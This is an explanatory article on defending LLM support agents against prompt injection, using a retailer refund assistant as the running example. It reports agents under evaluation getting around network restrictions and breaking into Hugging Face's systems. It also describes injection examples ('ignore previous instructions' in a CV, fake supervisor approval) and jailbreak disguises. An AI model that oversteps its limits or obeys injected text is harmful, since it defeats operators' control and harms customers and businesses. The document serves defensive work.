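# Secure architecture, input validation and incident response alongside LLM guardrails

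## The parts of an LLM application and the protections around it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing. On its own, it only produces text. An LLM application is the ordinary software that a company builds around an LLM to collect its input and act on its output.

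Most builders of LLM applications add guardrails, which are checks that inspect text entering or leaving a model and can block or change it. A guardrail is usually a trained classifier, a second LLM or a programmed rule. Guardrails make a successful attack less likely, but all of them let some attacks through, so builders also have to plan for those attacks. The plan should cover the application's design, strict checks on data, and an incident response that staff have practised.

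### One email, from arrival to refund

A retailer might run a support assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up orders, sends replies and issues refunds. A customer writes that the kettle in order 48213 arrived cracked and that she wants her £34.99 back. As the system handles her request, data crosses several trust boundaries, which are points where it passes between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust.

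The email crosses a trust boundary when it arrives. Anyone can write to a support address, and faking a sender's name takes little skill, so the whole message is untrusted input, meaning content that someone other than the operator or the authorised user could have written. This includes the subject line, the attachments and any white text on a white background.

Next the application assembles a prompt by putting the email below the system prompt, where the developers have described the assistant's job and the refund policy in plain English. This erases the boundary between the developers' sentences and the stranger's, because both are now part of a single run of text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists four practices behind many attacks on deployed LLM applications, and the first is steering a model with instructions in the prompt.

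To look up an order, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for ordinary software to do something, such as query a database or send an email. The model cannot open the order database itself. Here the call names the lookup tool and the number 48213. The application runs the lookup and adds the order record to the prompt. Builders easily overlook the boundary between the database and the prompt because the database belongs to the retailer, but customers filled in parts of it, including the delivery notes, the gift message and the name field. Text written by a stranger can be in a trusted database for months before a model receives it.

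With the record in the prompt, the model produces a second tool call, for a refund of £34.99 to the card used for the order. The boundary between that output and the payment system should worry the retailer most, because beyond it the model's text triggers a payment. Ge (2026) writes in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* that a failure can now cause an irreversible change to a system as well as wrong text.

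The last step is the reply, which sends data outside the company. Anything in the prompt at that point can end up in the customer's inbox, including another customer's address if an earlier lookup fetched the wrong record.

The model chose the sequence "look up, then refund, then reply" itself, which makes the assistant an agent, meaning an LLM application in which the model chooses a series of tool calls to reach a goal. The result of each call goes back into the prompt, so outside text can influence the next step at every turn of the loop. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that checks on the input and output cover the whole exchange for a model without memory or tools, which takes one input and gives one output, but not for an agent. One of Chu's reasons is that actions the system permits individually can cause harm in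 combination. For example, the assistant is allowed to look up orders and send replies, but if it looks up one customer's order and sends the details to another customer, the retailer has a data breach.

### What an attacker can try

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in an email, a web page or a file. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a company that uses an LLM to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. For the support assistant, the injected text might be a line at the foot of the kettle email saying that a supervisor has already approved refunds on every order from the past year.

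A jailbreak is a prompt a user writes to get a model to produce what it was trained or told to refuse. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about LLM security, complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. The confusion matters in practice because a filter for harmful content can detect the output of a typical jailbreak but may miss an injection. An injection can be worded politely throughout, and the harm is in what the assistant then does.

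NIST classifies an attack as direct or indirect by whether the attacker is the system's primary user. This distinction is hard to apply in customer support, because a customer writing to a support address is partly a user and partly an outsider. The retailer loses the money in either case, so it doesn't need to settle the classification.

NIST sorts the aims of attacks on generative AI into four groups, and all four apply to a shop's assistant. A false refund violates the system's integrity, a leaked address compromises privacy, and a flood of emails that stalls the assistant disrupts its availability. Getting the assistant to write malware is what NIST calls misuse. A defence that works well against malware requests may do nothing to prevent false refunds.

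Researchers compare defences by attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. This rate depends heavily on who is attacking. An adaptive attack is adjusted to the particular defence it faces. For example, an attacker who knows which classifier the retailer runs can try wordings against a private copy until one passes, and only then send the email. A low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop an adaptive attacker.

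### What the guardrail products do

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source guardrail framework, which is software for attaching guardrails to a model and configuring them. It calls its checks "rails". NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds, and *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* gives the order in which they apply to a message. In the retailer's case, an input rail would examine the email before the model receives it and let it through, alter it or reject it. If the assistant draws on a store of help articles, retrieval rails filter the passages it finds. Dialog rails keep a conversation to a path the developers have set. Execution rails control which tools can run and check their inputs and outputs, so one of these would check the refund call. An output rail examines the reply before it goes out.

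According to NVIDIA, input and output rails are the most common. Using only these rails is reasonable for a chatbot that only talks, but in the support assistant it would leave the refund call, the one step that moves money, without its own check. Ge describes NeMo as a tool for controlling dialogue that cannot intercept tool calls at all. NVIDIA's documentation contradicts this, though a builder still has to configure the execution rails.

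The criticism fits Llama Guard better. Llama Guard 4 is a 12-billion-parameter LLM from Meta. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, it takes a conversation and a list of harm categories, then outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" and the categories that the text violates. Builders can run it on the user's messages, the model's answers, or both. The standard list has fourteen categories, including violent crimes, hate, self-harm and defamation, but not prompt injection. The non-violent crimes category includes fraud, but it covers content that helps people commit fraud, and a courteous line about a supervisor's approval contains little that a classifier could flag. Builders can also write their own categories.

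Meta has a separate tool for attacks on the prompt. Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of much smaller classifiers that label text "benign" or "malicious". They take at most 512 tokens at a time, so the application has to split a long email into segments and scan each one. Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, defines text as malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, even if it is harmless or wouldn't work. The first version also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it because the objective proved "too broad to be useful". That was a sensible engineering decision, but it leaves a gap where the retailer is exposed, because the line about the supervisor's approval supplies a false fact without trying to override any instructions. Meta also lists adaptive attacks among the tool's limitations.

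Guardrails AI, a company with a framework of the same name, lists 65 ready-made checks, which it calls validators, in *The Guardrails Hub*. Some use a trained model or a second LLM, such as Detect Jailbreak and a wrapper around Llama Guard. Others are a few lines of plain code. Valid Length checks that a text's length is within set limits, Valid Range does the same for a number, Valid Choices checks that a value is on a list, and one validator passes only when its input is exactly two words. NVIDIA's *GuardrailsAI Integration* shows how to run these validators as input or output rails inside NeMo, so one configuration file can include both a jailbreak detector and a test for well-formed data.

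Product names don't reliably show whether a check is a guardrail or ordinary input validation (accepting data only if it meets explicit criteria of type, size, format and value). A reviewer who reads "we use Guardrails AI" in a design document can hardly tell which kind of protection is in place. Reviewers can learn more from what each check depends on. A check that a refund is between zero and £34.99 gives the same result however persuasive the email was, whereas a classifier's result depends on the wording, which the attacker chooses.

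### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have seen a similar problem with SQL, the language applications use to query databases. For years, many websites built their queries by inserting a visitor's input directly into the SQL. Suppose a page looks up an account by name, and a visitor types `tom' or '1'='1`. When the site puts that input between the quotation marks in its query, the condition becomes "the name is tom, or 1 equals 1". The second half is true of every row, so the database returns every account.

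Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer first defines all the SQL code, with a placeholder for the name, and passes the name in afterwards, so the database treats whatever the visitor types as data. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit body for software security, uses the same input as an example. The database looks for a user whose name is literally the whole string `tom' or '1'='1` and finds nobody.

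OWASP also warns of a problem that isn't limited to SQL. An attacker can skip the injection and submit a valid value that belongs to someone else, such as another customer's account name. The application has permission to fetch that record even though the visitor does not. This second problem is known as the confused deputy, a name from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 account of an incident at the computer time-sharing company Tymshare.

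Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write his debugging output to it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records.

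Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. If the compiler refuses that one file name, other sensitive files remain exposed, and somebody must update the compiler whenever a new one appears. If it refuses the whole directory, it blocks people with a legitimate reason to write there. The compiler held authority from both the customer and the company, and could not indicate which it was relying on for a given write. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer must supply one for the debugging output. The customer cannot direct that output to the billing file without having a capability for it.

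The support assistant is in the same position as the compiler because it acts on a stranger's words with the retailer's authority to issue refunds. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), bases his argument on this similarity in a December 2025 post on the NCSC's blog.

He grants that prompt injection looks like SQL injection, since in both an attacker supplies data that the system treats as an instruction. But a SQL database engine executes instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query, so engineers can enforce the distinction with parameterised queries. He finds no such distinction inside an LLM, where there is "only ever 'next token'". The model treats the system prompt and the kettle email alike, as text from which to predict more text. The known countermeasures are to detect injections, train models to prioritise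 the developer's instructions, and mark which part of the prompt is data. All of them try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so they can make attacks harder but cannot rule them out.

David C therefore proposes to stop treating prompt injection as a kind of code injection and to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could be fixed because its code determined which capability to use for each job. If a model has two capabilities, its choice between them still depends on the text in the prompt, part of which the attacker wrote. He concludes that builders have to limit the risk by design. They should assume that anyone who can write to the model can use its tools, constrain its actions with safeguards that contain no LLM, and lower its privileges when it handles text from an outside party. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk,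 an LLM may be the wrong choice. He is wary of any product whose makers claim that it can "stop" prompt injection.

Modern prompts label text as the developer's, the user's or the result of a tool call, but these labels do not work as a boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes that measure, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a passage. Text that imitated a trusted role registered as that role, whatever its label.

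NIST calls the flaw "similar" to the one behind SQL injection and mostly agrees with David C. Both say that data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels, but David C disputes the hope that a similar flaw will have a similar cure. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection. He is writing about current models, and a model with a real second channel for data would undercut his argument. A retailer that deploys an assistant today does not have such a model, so it has to build on the assumption that some email will eventually mislead the assistant.

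On that assumption, a builder or reviewer has four separate questions to answer. One product may contain several kinds of check, so sorting protections by these questions is safer than sorting them by product name.

| Protection | Question | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Does this text look hostile? | A classifier scores the kettle email before the model receives it |
| Validation | Does this data have the permitted form? | Software rejects a refund amount that is not a number or exceeds the order total |
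| Architecture | What can a misled model reach? | The refund tool works only on orders that belong to the verified sender |
| Incident response | How soon do people notice, stop and repair harm? | Staff see refunds jump, switch off the refund tool and recover the money |

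## What guardrails catch and what they miss

### The threshold

Most guardrail classifiers output a score, often between 0 and 1, and the builder picks a threshold above which the application treats the text as an attack. Suppose the retailer's classifier gives an ordinary complaint a score of 0.2 and the email with the line about the supervisor's approval a score of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 catches the injection, but 0.7 misses it. An honest customer's email that says "ignore my last email, I want to return the toaster instead" might also score 0.6, and then any threshold that catches the injection also flags the customer's email.

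A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured one detector at several settings. It caught 20.5% of indirect injections when it flagged 0.4% of harmless text, and 60.4% when it flagged 3.0%. Raising the false positive rate further, to 4.4%, increased detection only to 64.9%.

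A detection rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate, since a program that flags every email detects every attack. Researchers often report a single summary figure called the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold, because the figure covers all possible thresholds, including many that no retailer could use.

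### Scores on unfamiliar text

Fomin, of the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included jailbreaks, plain requests for harmful content, attempts to extract a password, and injections hidden in emails, code and tool results. The harmless material included general questions and real business emails from the Enron corpus. Fomin trained simple classifiers that read an LLM's internal activity as it processes a prompt and predict whether the prompt is an attack.

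Researchers usually mix all the datasets, train a classifier on most of the prompts and test it on the rest. The main classifier had an AUC of 0.996 on that test. Fomin also trained it on every dataset except one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, and the AUC fell to 0.912. When Fomin repeated the comparison on four LLMs from three families, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

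The results for individual datasets are more worrying than the AUC of 0.912. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on the password attacks, and from 94.5% to 69.1% on a dataset that was half attacks and half harmless text, where guessing would score 50%. On one dataset, accuracy fell only 1.2 points. For a retailer that reads email, the most important result is the false-positive rate on the Enron archive. A classifier trained on part of the archive wrongly flagged under 1% of the remaining emails, but without any Enron emails in its training data, it flagged 17.4% of them.

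The likely reason is that a prompt's source can reveal whether it is an attack. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a classifier can score well by learning that anything resembling an Enron email is harmless. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Such a shortcut fails on text from new sources. Fomin does not consider the explanation proven, because removing the features that looked most like shortcuts barely changed the results. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

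The retailer's customer mail doesn't resemble any of the 18 datasets, so the retailer can't know how well a detector works on that mail without testing it. It also can't copy a threshold from elsewhere, because the best threshold in Fomin's tests ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another.

Fomin also ran ready-made detectors and an "LLM judge", a general-purpose LLM prompted to judge whether a text is safe, on the corpus. Llama Guard 3 is the version before Meta's current one.

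| Detector | Indirect injections flagged | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI Guard v2 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset prompt-injection v2 | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
| LLM judge, basic prompt | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| LLM judge, prompt that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| LLM judge, prompt with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
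| LLM judge, prompt that assigns a "security analyst" role | 93.0% | 18.9% |

ProtectAI and Deepset each built their detector by training the same small language model further on prompt injections. The description "fine-tuned to detect prompt injection" fits both products equally well, but they fail in opposite ways. ProtectAI's misses most indirect injections, while Deepset's flagged 99.8% of attacks of all kinds but also four out of five harmless texts.

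The judge's results come from a smaller sample of about 10,000 prompts, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rows above them. The judge also runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, and a current one would probably do better. Still, with the same model in all four rows, detection ranged from 11% to 93% depending on the prompt alone. Some of that range reflects the usual trade-off between detection and false alarms. The "security analyst" prompt caught the most attacks, but it also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, and Fomin considers it unfit for deployment. But naming indirect injection in the prompt more than doubled detection and reduced false alarms, so careful wording can improve both. Because a judge gives only a yes or a no, a builder can't adjust it gradually, as they could with a score.

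As Fomin states, none of these tests involved an attacker who adapts to the detector. Detection rates would probably be lower against such an attacker.

### A hundred bad emails among 100,000

Suppose the retailer receives 100,000 emails a day and 100 of them carry an injection. It uses the LLM judge with three examples in its prompt, which flags 46% of injections and 3.5% of harmless text. Of the 100 injections, the judge catches 46 and misses 54. Of the 99,900 harmless emails, it flags about 3,500. The share of alerts that are real is then:

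46 ÷ (46 + 3,500) ≈ 1.3%

Only about one alert in 77 concerns an actual attack, even though the judge isn't especially bad. Harmless emails outnumber injections by 999 to 1, so even a low false positive rate produces far more false alarms than there are attacks. Catching all 100 injections at the same false positive rate would hardly help, since only 2.8% of alerts would be real. Reducing false alarms helps much more. With Prompt Guard 2's rates, the retailer would get about 400 false alarms a day and 8.5% of alerts would be real, though 63 injections would get through. For half of the judge's alerts to be real, its false positive rate would have to be below 0.05%.

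The response to an alert should depend on these numbers. If the application blocks every flagged email, the retailer turns away 3,500 honest customers a day to stop 46 attacks. If it holds them all for review and each takes two minutes, the reviewers need about 118 hours a day, the work of roughly sixteen full-time staff. Few reviewers would stay alert while reading 76 harmless emails for every malicious one.

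A better default is to let the assistant continue with fewer permissions. It could still look up the order in a flagged email and send a standard acknowledgement, but a member of staff would have to handle any refund. Most of the 3,500 honest customers would notice little, though those who wanted a refund would wait longer. Blocking still makes sense for the few emails with extremely high scores, provided the detector gives scores and the sender has another way to reach the shop. Holding for review makes sense when a flagged email is about to trigger an unusually large payment. The retailer should at least log every alert, since logging takes little effort and the records will be useful if something goes wrong, even though logging alone stops nothing.

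Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar compromise. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request as related to hacking, an older, less capable model answers it on most interfaces. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepts that its classifiers will block some benign uses, but the fallback makes these mistakes less disruptive for users.

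The application must not treat an email as safe just because the detector didn't flag it. In the example, the detector misses 54 injected emails a day. Attackers can also try again with different wording. If each attempt has an independent 54% chance of passing, an attacker who sends two emails has a 79% chance of getting at least one through.

### Where guardrails do well

False alarms are much less of a problem when a first check that uses little compute only decides which texts get a closer look. Anthropic has built its constitutional classifiers this way. These guardrails are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed. For instance, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals,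 a treaty category that includes nerve agents.

The first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic. It also increased computation by 23.7% and made Claude refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer, and in later testing attackers exploited this separation. Some told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer on its own looked like a recipe.

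*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Anthropic built in response. Anthropic first replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This more than halved the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities, but it used 50% more computation than the separate checks. To reduce the computation, Anthropic put a linear probe in front of the classifier. The probe is a very small classifier that reuses numbers the model has already computed while generating its answer, so it adds almost no computation. It scores every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Because a flag from the probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal, its threshold can be low.

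The results, published in January 2026, are the strongest case for guardrails so far. In a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, and it adds only about 1% to the computation required. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about such weapons. An attack counted as working on a question if it produced an answer with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's. The testers found one attack that worked on more than five of the questions and none that worked on all eight.

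Anthropic compares the 0.05% with the first generation's 0.38%, but the version of the older system in the paper's own comparison refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the improvement on that measure is modest. Testers in the bounty programme found no attack on an intermediate version of the system that worked on all eight questions. A footnote reports that experts outside the programme did find such attacks, using automated tools and considerable effort, so a clean result depends partly on who does the testing.

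The retailer shouldn't expect similar numbers for prompt injection. "Approve the refunds" is an attack only when a stranger writes it, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. Disguising a request also hinders a would-be weapon maker more than an attacker who wants £34.99, because it can weaken the model's grasp of science, which only the weapon maker needs. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks that scramble the request and the answer, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

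Llama Guard showed the same pattern in Fomin's tests, flagging 97.4% of the requests for harmful content but only 27.4% of the indirect injections.

A support assistant can also do harm through what its replies say, and a guardrail is hard to replace there. The assistant might insult a customer, tell the owner of the cracked kettle to seal it with tape and keep using it, or mention that a neighbour's parcel is late because she has been in hospital. A simple rule can find a card number in a reply, but nobody can write a rule that covers every way of revealing that someone is ill. Permissions don't help much either, because the assistant is allowed to send replies and may have had a good reason to read the order notes. Something has to check the meaning of each reply before it goes out, and at 100,000 emails a day that will usually be another model.

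### Whether robust models and guardrails are enough

The record of earlier defences suggests that an application needs more protection than a model trained to resist attacks and good guardrails around it, though some builders would disagree. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper at USENIX Security 2026, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

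Models have improved since then, and the best evidence for the optimistic view is in Anthropic's system card from September 2026. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with 1,804 indirect injections, selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with fifteen. No attack succeeded in the tool-use scenarios, which are the closest to a support assistant. For other developers' models, an attacker's chance of success with fifteen attempts was 9.2% for the best model and between 24% and 53% for most. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without guardrails specific to prompt injection, while the other developers' models may have had extra safeguards. Many of Anthropic's products add probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and its coding tool also has a classifier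 that blocks dangerous tool calls.

These figures alone don't show that a builder can skip stricter engineering, because the test used a fixed set of attacks that nobody had designed for Fable 5.1. Anthropic warns that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security". The risk also depends on where the model runs and how many attempts an attacker gets. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported on tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, in which one attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

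Even if the 0.1% carried over to the retailer's mail, 100 injections a day would mean one success every ten days. That rate may be acceptable if each success costs £34.99, but not if a single success can trigger refunds on a year of orders.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and several American universities, argues against using the model's own behaviour as the only security boundary. It grants that defences in and around the model can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that controls elsewhere in the system add expense and inconvenience. But instructions in ordinary language, such as "Refund anyone who seems to have a fair complaint", are ambiguous, so a model's reading of them is a poor basis for granting permission. A model's behaviour also varies from run to run, and even with the randomness switched off, an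 attacker can change the input until the model does something forbidden. The paper recommends leaving the final decision to a reference monitor, a component outside the model that permits or refuses each requested action according to a written policy.

The two sides disagree about how much protection layering models adds. Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat its probes and its tool-call classifier "independently". If so, the failure rates multiply, and two layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks optimised separately for the model and for its guard got past both together. In that case, multiplying the rates makes the combination look safer than it is. According to the paper, using another LLM as the reference monitor doesn't solve this, because nobody can state exactly which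 actions an LLM will permit, let alone prove that it will follow the policy.

Controls outside the model can also fail, an objection the paper addresses. In one incident, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a shared software-package service to get around network restrictions, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper argues that the restrictions had left a route open, which doesn't show that containment is hopeless. That is true, but the same could be said of any barrier that fails. The paper also concedes that turning people's intentions into a correct written policy is an unsolved problem.

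The paper still has the stronger argument on refunds. "Never refund more than the customer paid for this order" takes a few lines of ordinary code that no email can override, and it is much easier to check than a shared package service. The argument is weaker where no such rule exists. A few lines of code can't recognise bad advice about a kettle, so the best protection available there may be a robust model and a guardrail, with people checking some of the replies.

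### What to rely on a guardrail for

A retailer can rely on a guardrail to filter out many crude and familiar attacks and to stop most plainly abusive or dangerous replies. If the guardrail flags an email, the retailer can also handle that email more carefully. It should not use a guardrail to authorise refunds or to control whose orders the assistant may open.

Before launch, the retailer should run the detector on several thousand of its own past emails, with some injections added, and count the alerts. Neither a vendor's published rates nor Fomin's can replace this test. The retailer also has to measure separately how much the guardrail adds to a model that already refuses most attacks.

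The retailer is using the guardrail sensibly if losing it for an afternoon would mean only a few unpleasant replies and some extra work for the staff. If a stranger could empty the refund account in that time, the retailer is relying on the guardrail for protection that another part of the system should provide.

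## Choosing an application design that limits what untrusted text can do

### Mapping the worst case

Before choosing a design for the support assistant, the retailer should list what the model reads, what private data it can access, and what it can change or send. In a careless first version, the model reads customers' emails, attachments, help articles and whole order records. It can access every customer's orders because the lookup tool accepts any order number. It can also refund any order and send any text to any address.

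The retailer should then follow David C's advice and assume that an attacker has those powers directly. This way, it doesn't have to guess which emails would fool which model, and the answer stays valid when it switches models.

| Power in the first version | What an attacker could do with it | A narrower power |
|---|---|---|
| Look up any order by its number | Collect names and addresses by trying one number after another | Look up only the verified sender's orders |
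| Refund any amount to any card | Empty the refund account | Request a refund to the original card, which other software approves or refuses |
| Send any text to any address | Send scams from the retailer's real address | Reply only to the person who wrote |

An attacker needs two of these powers, the lookup and the reply, to steal a neighbour's order details. Restricting either one blocks the theft, and restricting both keeps the data safe if one restriction has a bug.

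To decide how narrow a power should be, David C uses a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The customer with the cracked kettle may see her own orders and ask for a refund but can't approve it, so a model that has read her email should have the same limits. Until the retailer has confirmed who sent the email, the model should get only what any stranger gets, such as public help articles and a sign-in link.

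A prompt often contains text from several people. On a cautious reading of the rule, the model then keeps only the privileges they all share. Suppose a friend bought the kettle as a present and wrote the gift message. The friend has no right to see the customer's other orders, so a model that has read the gift message shouldn't open them either. The easiest fix is to leave the gift message out of the record given to the model. The rule therefore affects which data a builder gives the model, as well as which tools.

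### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), from October of that year, is a quicker test. It concerns three properties of an agent:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that works unsupervised should have no more than two of these three within a session. If it needs all three, a person has to approve its actions, or another reliable check has to validate them.

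The first version of the support assistant has all three. The retailer could remove A by accepting mail only from people it trusts, but a public support address has to accept mail from strangers. Removing B would limit the assistant to general questions about returns and opening hours, and removing C would limit it to drafting replies and refunds for staff to approve. Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration partway through a session. For example, it can browse the web first and then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

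Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed Meta's rule, which covers changes to a system as well as the theft of data. His own "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally) covered only theft. But he soon objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as those inside a sealed test environment. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

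Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it also shows how easily a builder could misapply the rule. The refund tool counts under both B and C because it is a sensitive system and using it changes something. An assistant that reads emails and issues refunds therefore has all three properties, even if it sees no customer data. A builder who thinks B covers only private data would count two and approve the design. Meta also warns that people may confirm an action without reading the warning, and that the rule doesn't cover lesser harms such as false statements in a reply. The rule is good for spotting a dangerous design early, but the retailer still needs the worst-case table to decide whether a design is acceptable.

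### Reversibility, and when to leave the model out

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May 2026 (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency [CISA], 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and, until security practices and standards mature, to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

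One of the agencies' scenarios could happen to the retailer. In it, an organisation has an agent that sorts support tickets and retrieves account details. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without reviewing its access, and an attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't help, because the boundaries between them are weak.

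Read literally, the agencies' advice would keep agents away from refunds altogether. The retailer can meet the purpose of that advice by letting the model file a refund request and having ordinary software decide. Reversibility can also guide smaller choices. The retailer can cancel unspent store credit or a refund that waits in a queue for a day, but it can't take back an email, so replies may deserve tighter limits than small refunds even though they cost nothing to send.

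The agencies also tell organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping a low-value task. Many refunds don't need an LLM, and handling them without one removes the risk of prompt injection. A signed-in customer can pick order 48213 from a list, tick "arrived damaged" and upload a photo, and a short program can check the price and the delivery date.

An LLM is worth considering when requests arrive as free text and vary too much for a form. Even then, the retailer must either be able to tolerate the model's mistakes or have a rule outside the model that catches them. Closing a customer's account and deleting its history in response to an email meets neither condition, so that job should go to a form with a proper sign-in or to a person.

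### Six patterns and what each leaves to an attacker

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with current language models. They describe six designs for more limited agents, all based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title, assumes that an attacker who gets any text into a prompt controls everything the model then produces, including its tool calls, so security depends on where that output can go.

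In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results. A shop's chatbot might be able to send a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. Hostile text in an order record can't influence the model because it never reads the record. The customer's own message can still steer the choice, so every action on the list has to be safe whoever triggers it. Showing the last order is safe once the customer has signed in, but refunding it is safe only if the software behind the action checks the claim. The chatbot also can't answer a follow-up question about the order, since it never receives the order details.

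In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it sees their results. For example, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to John Doe plans to read the calendar and then email john.doe@company.com. An attacker who plants text in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but can control the body of the email.

A fixed plan gives only partial protection. Suppose the support assistant always looks up the order, writes a reply and sends it to the customer. An attacker buys the kettle as a present for the customer and writes in the gift message that she must ring a number to confirm her card details. The assistant follows its plan exactly, and the customer receives a scam from the retailer's real address. The arguments of a planned call can be dangerous too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant limited to finding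 and moving files could still move confidential ones to a public drive. The pattern also doesn't protect against the text that the plan is based on, so if the model plans from the kettle email, whoever wrote the email can influence the plan.

For jobs that involve many documents, the map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model, which returns a tightly restricted answer. Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. For example, an agent that sends this month's invoices to the accounts department could have a separate model check each file and return only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could be wrongly sent to the accounts department, but it couldn't affect the result for any other file. The retailer could count reports of cracked kettles in the same way. Each hostile email would add at most one false report, though an attacker could send many emails.

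Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answer is stored in a named variable, and the privileged model handles only the name. For example, the privileged model can ask for a reply to go to `$VAR1`, and ordinary software fills in the address when it sends the reply. An injection can't reach the privileged model, but it can control what the variable contains, so the reply may go to the attacker or include a scam.

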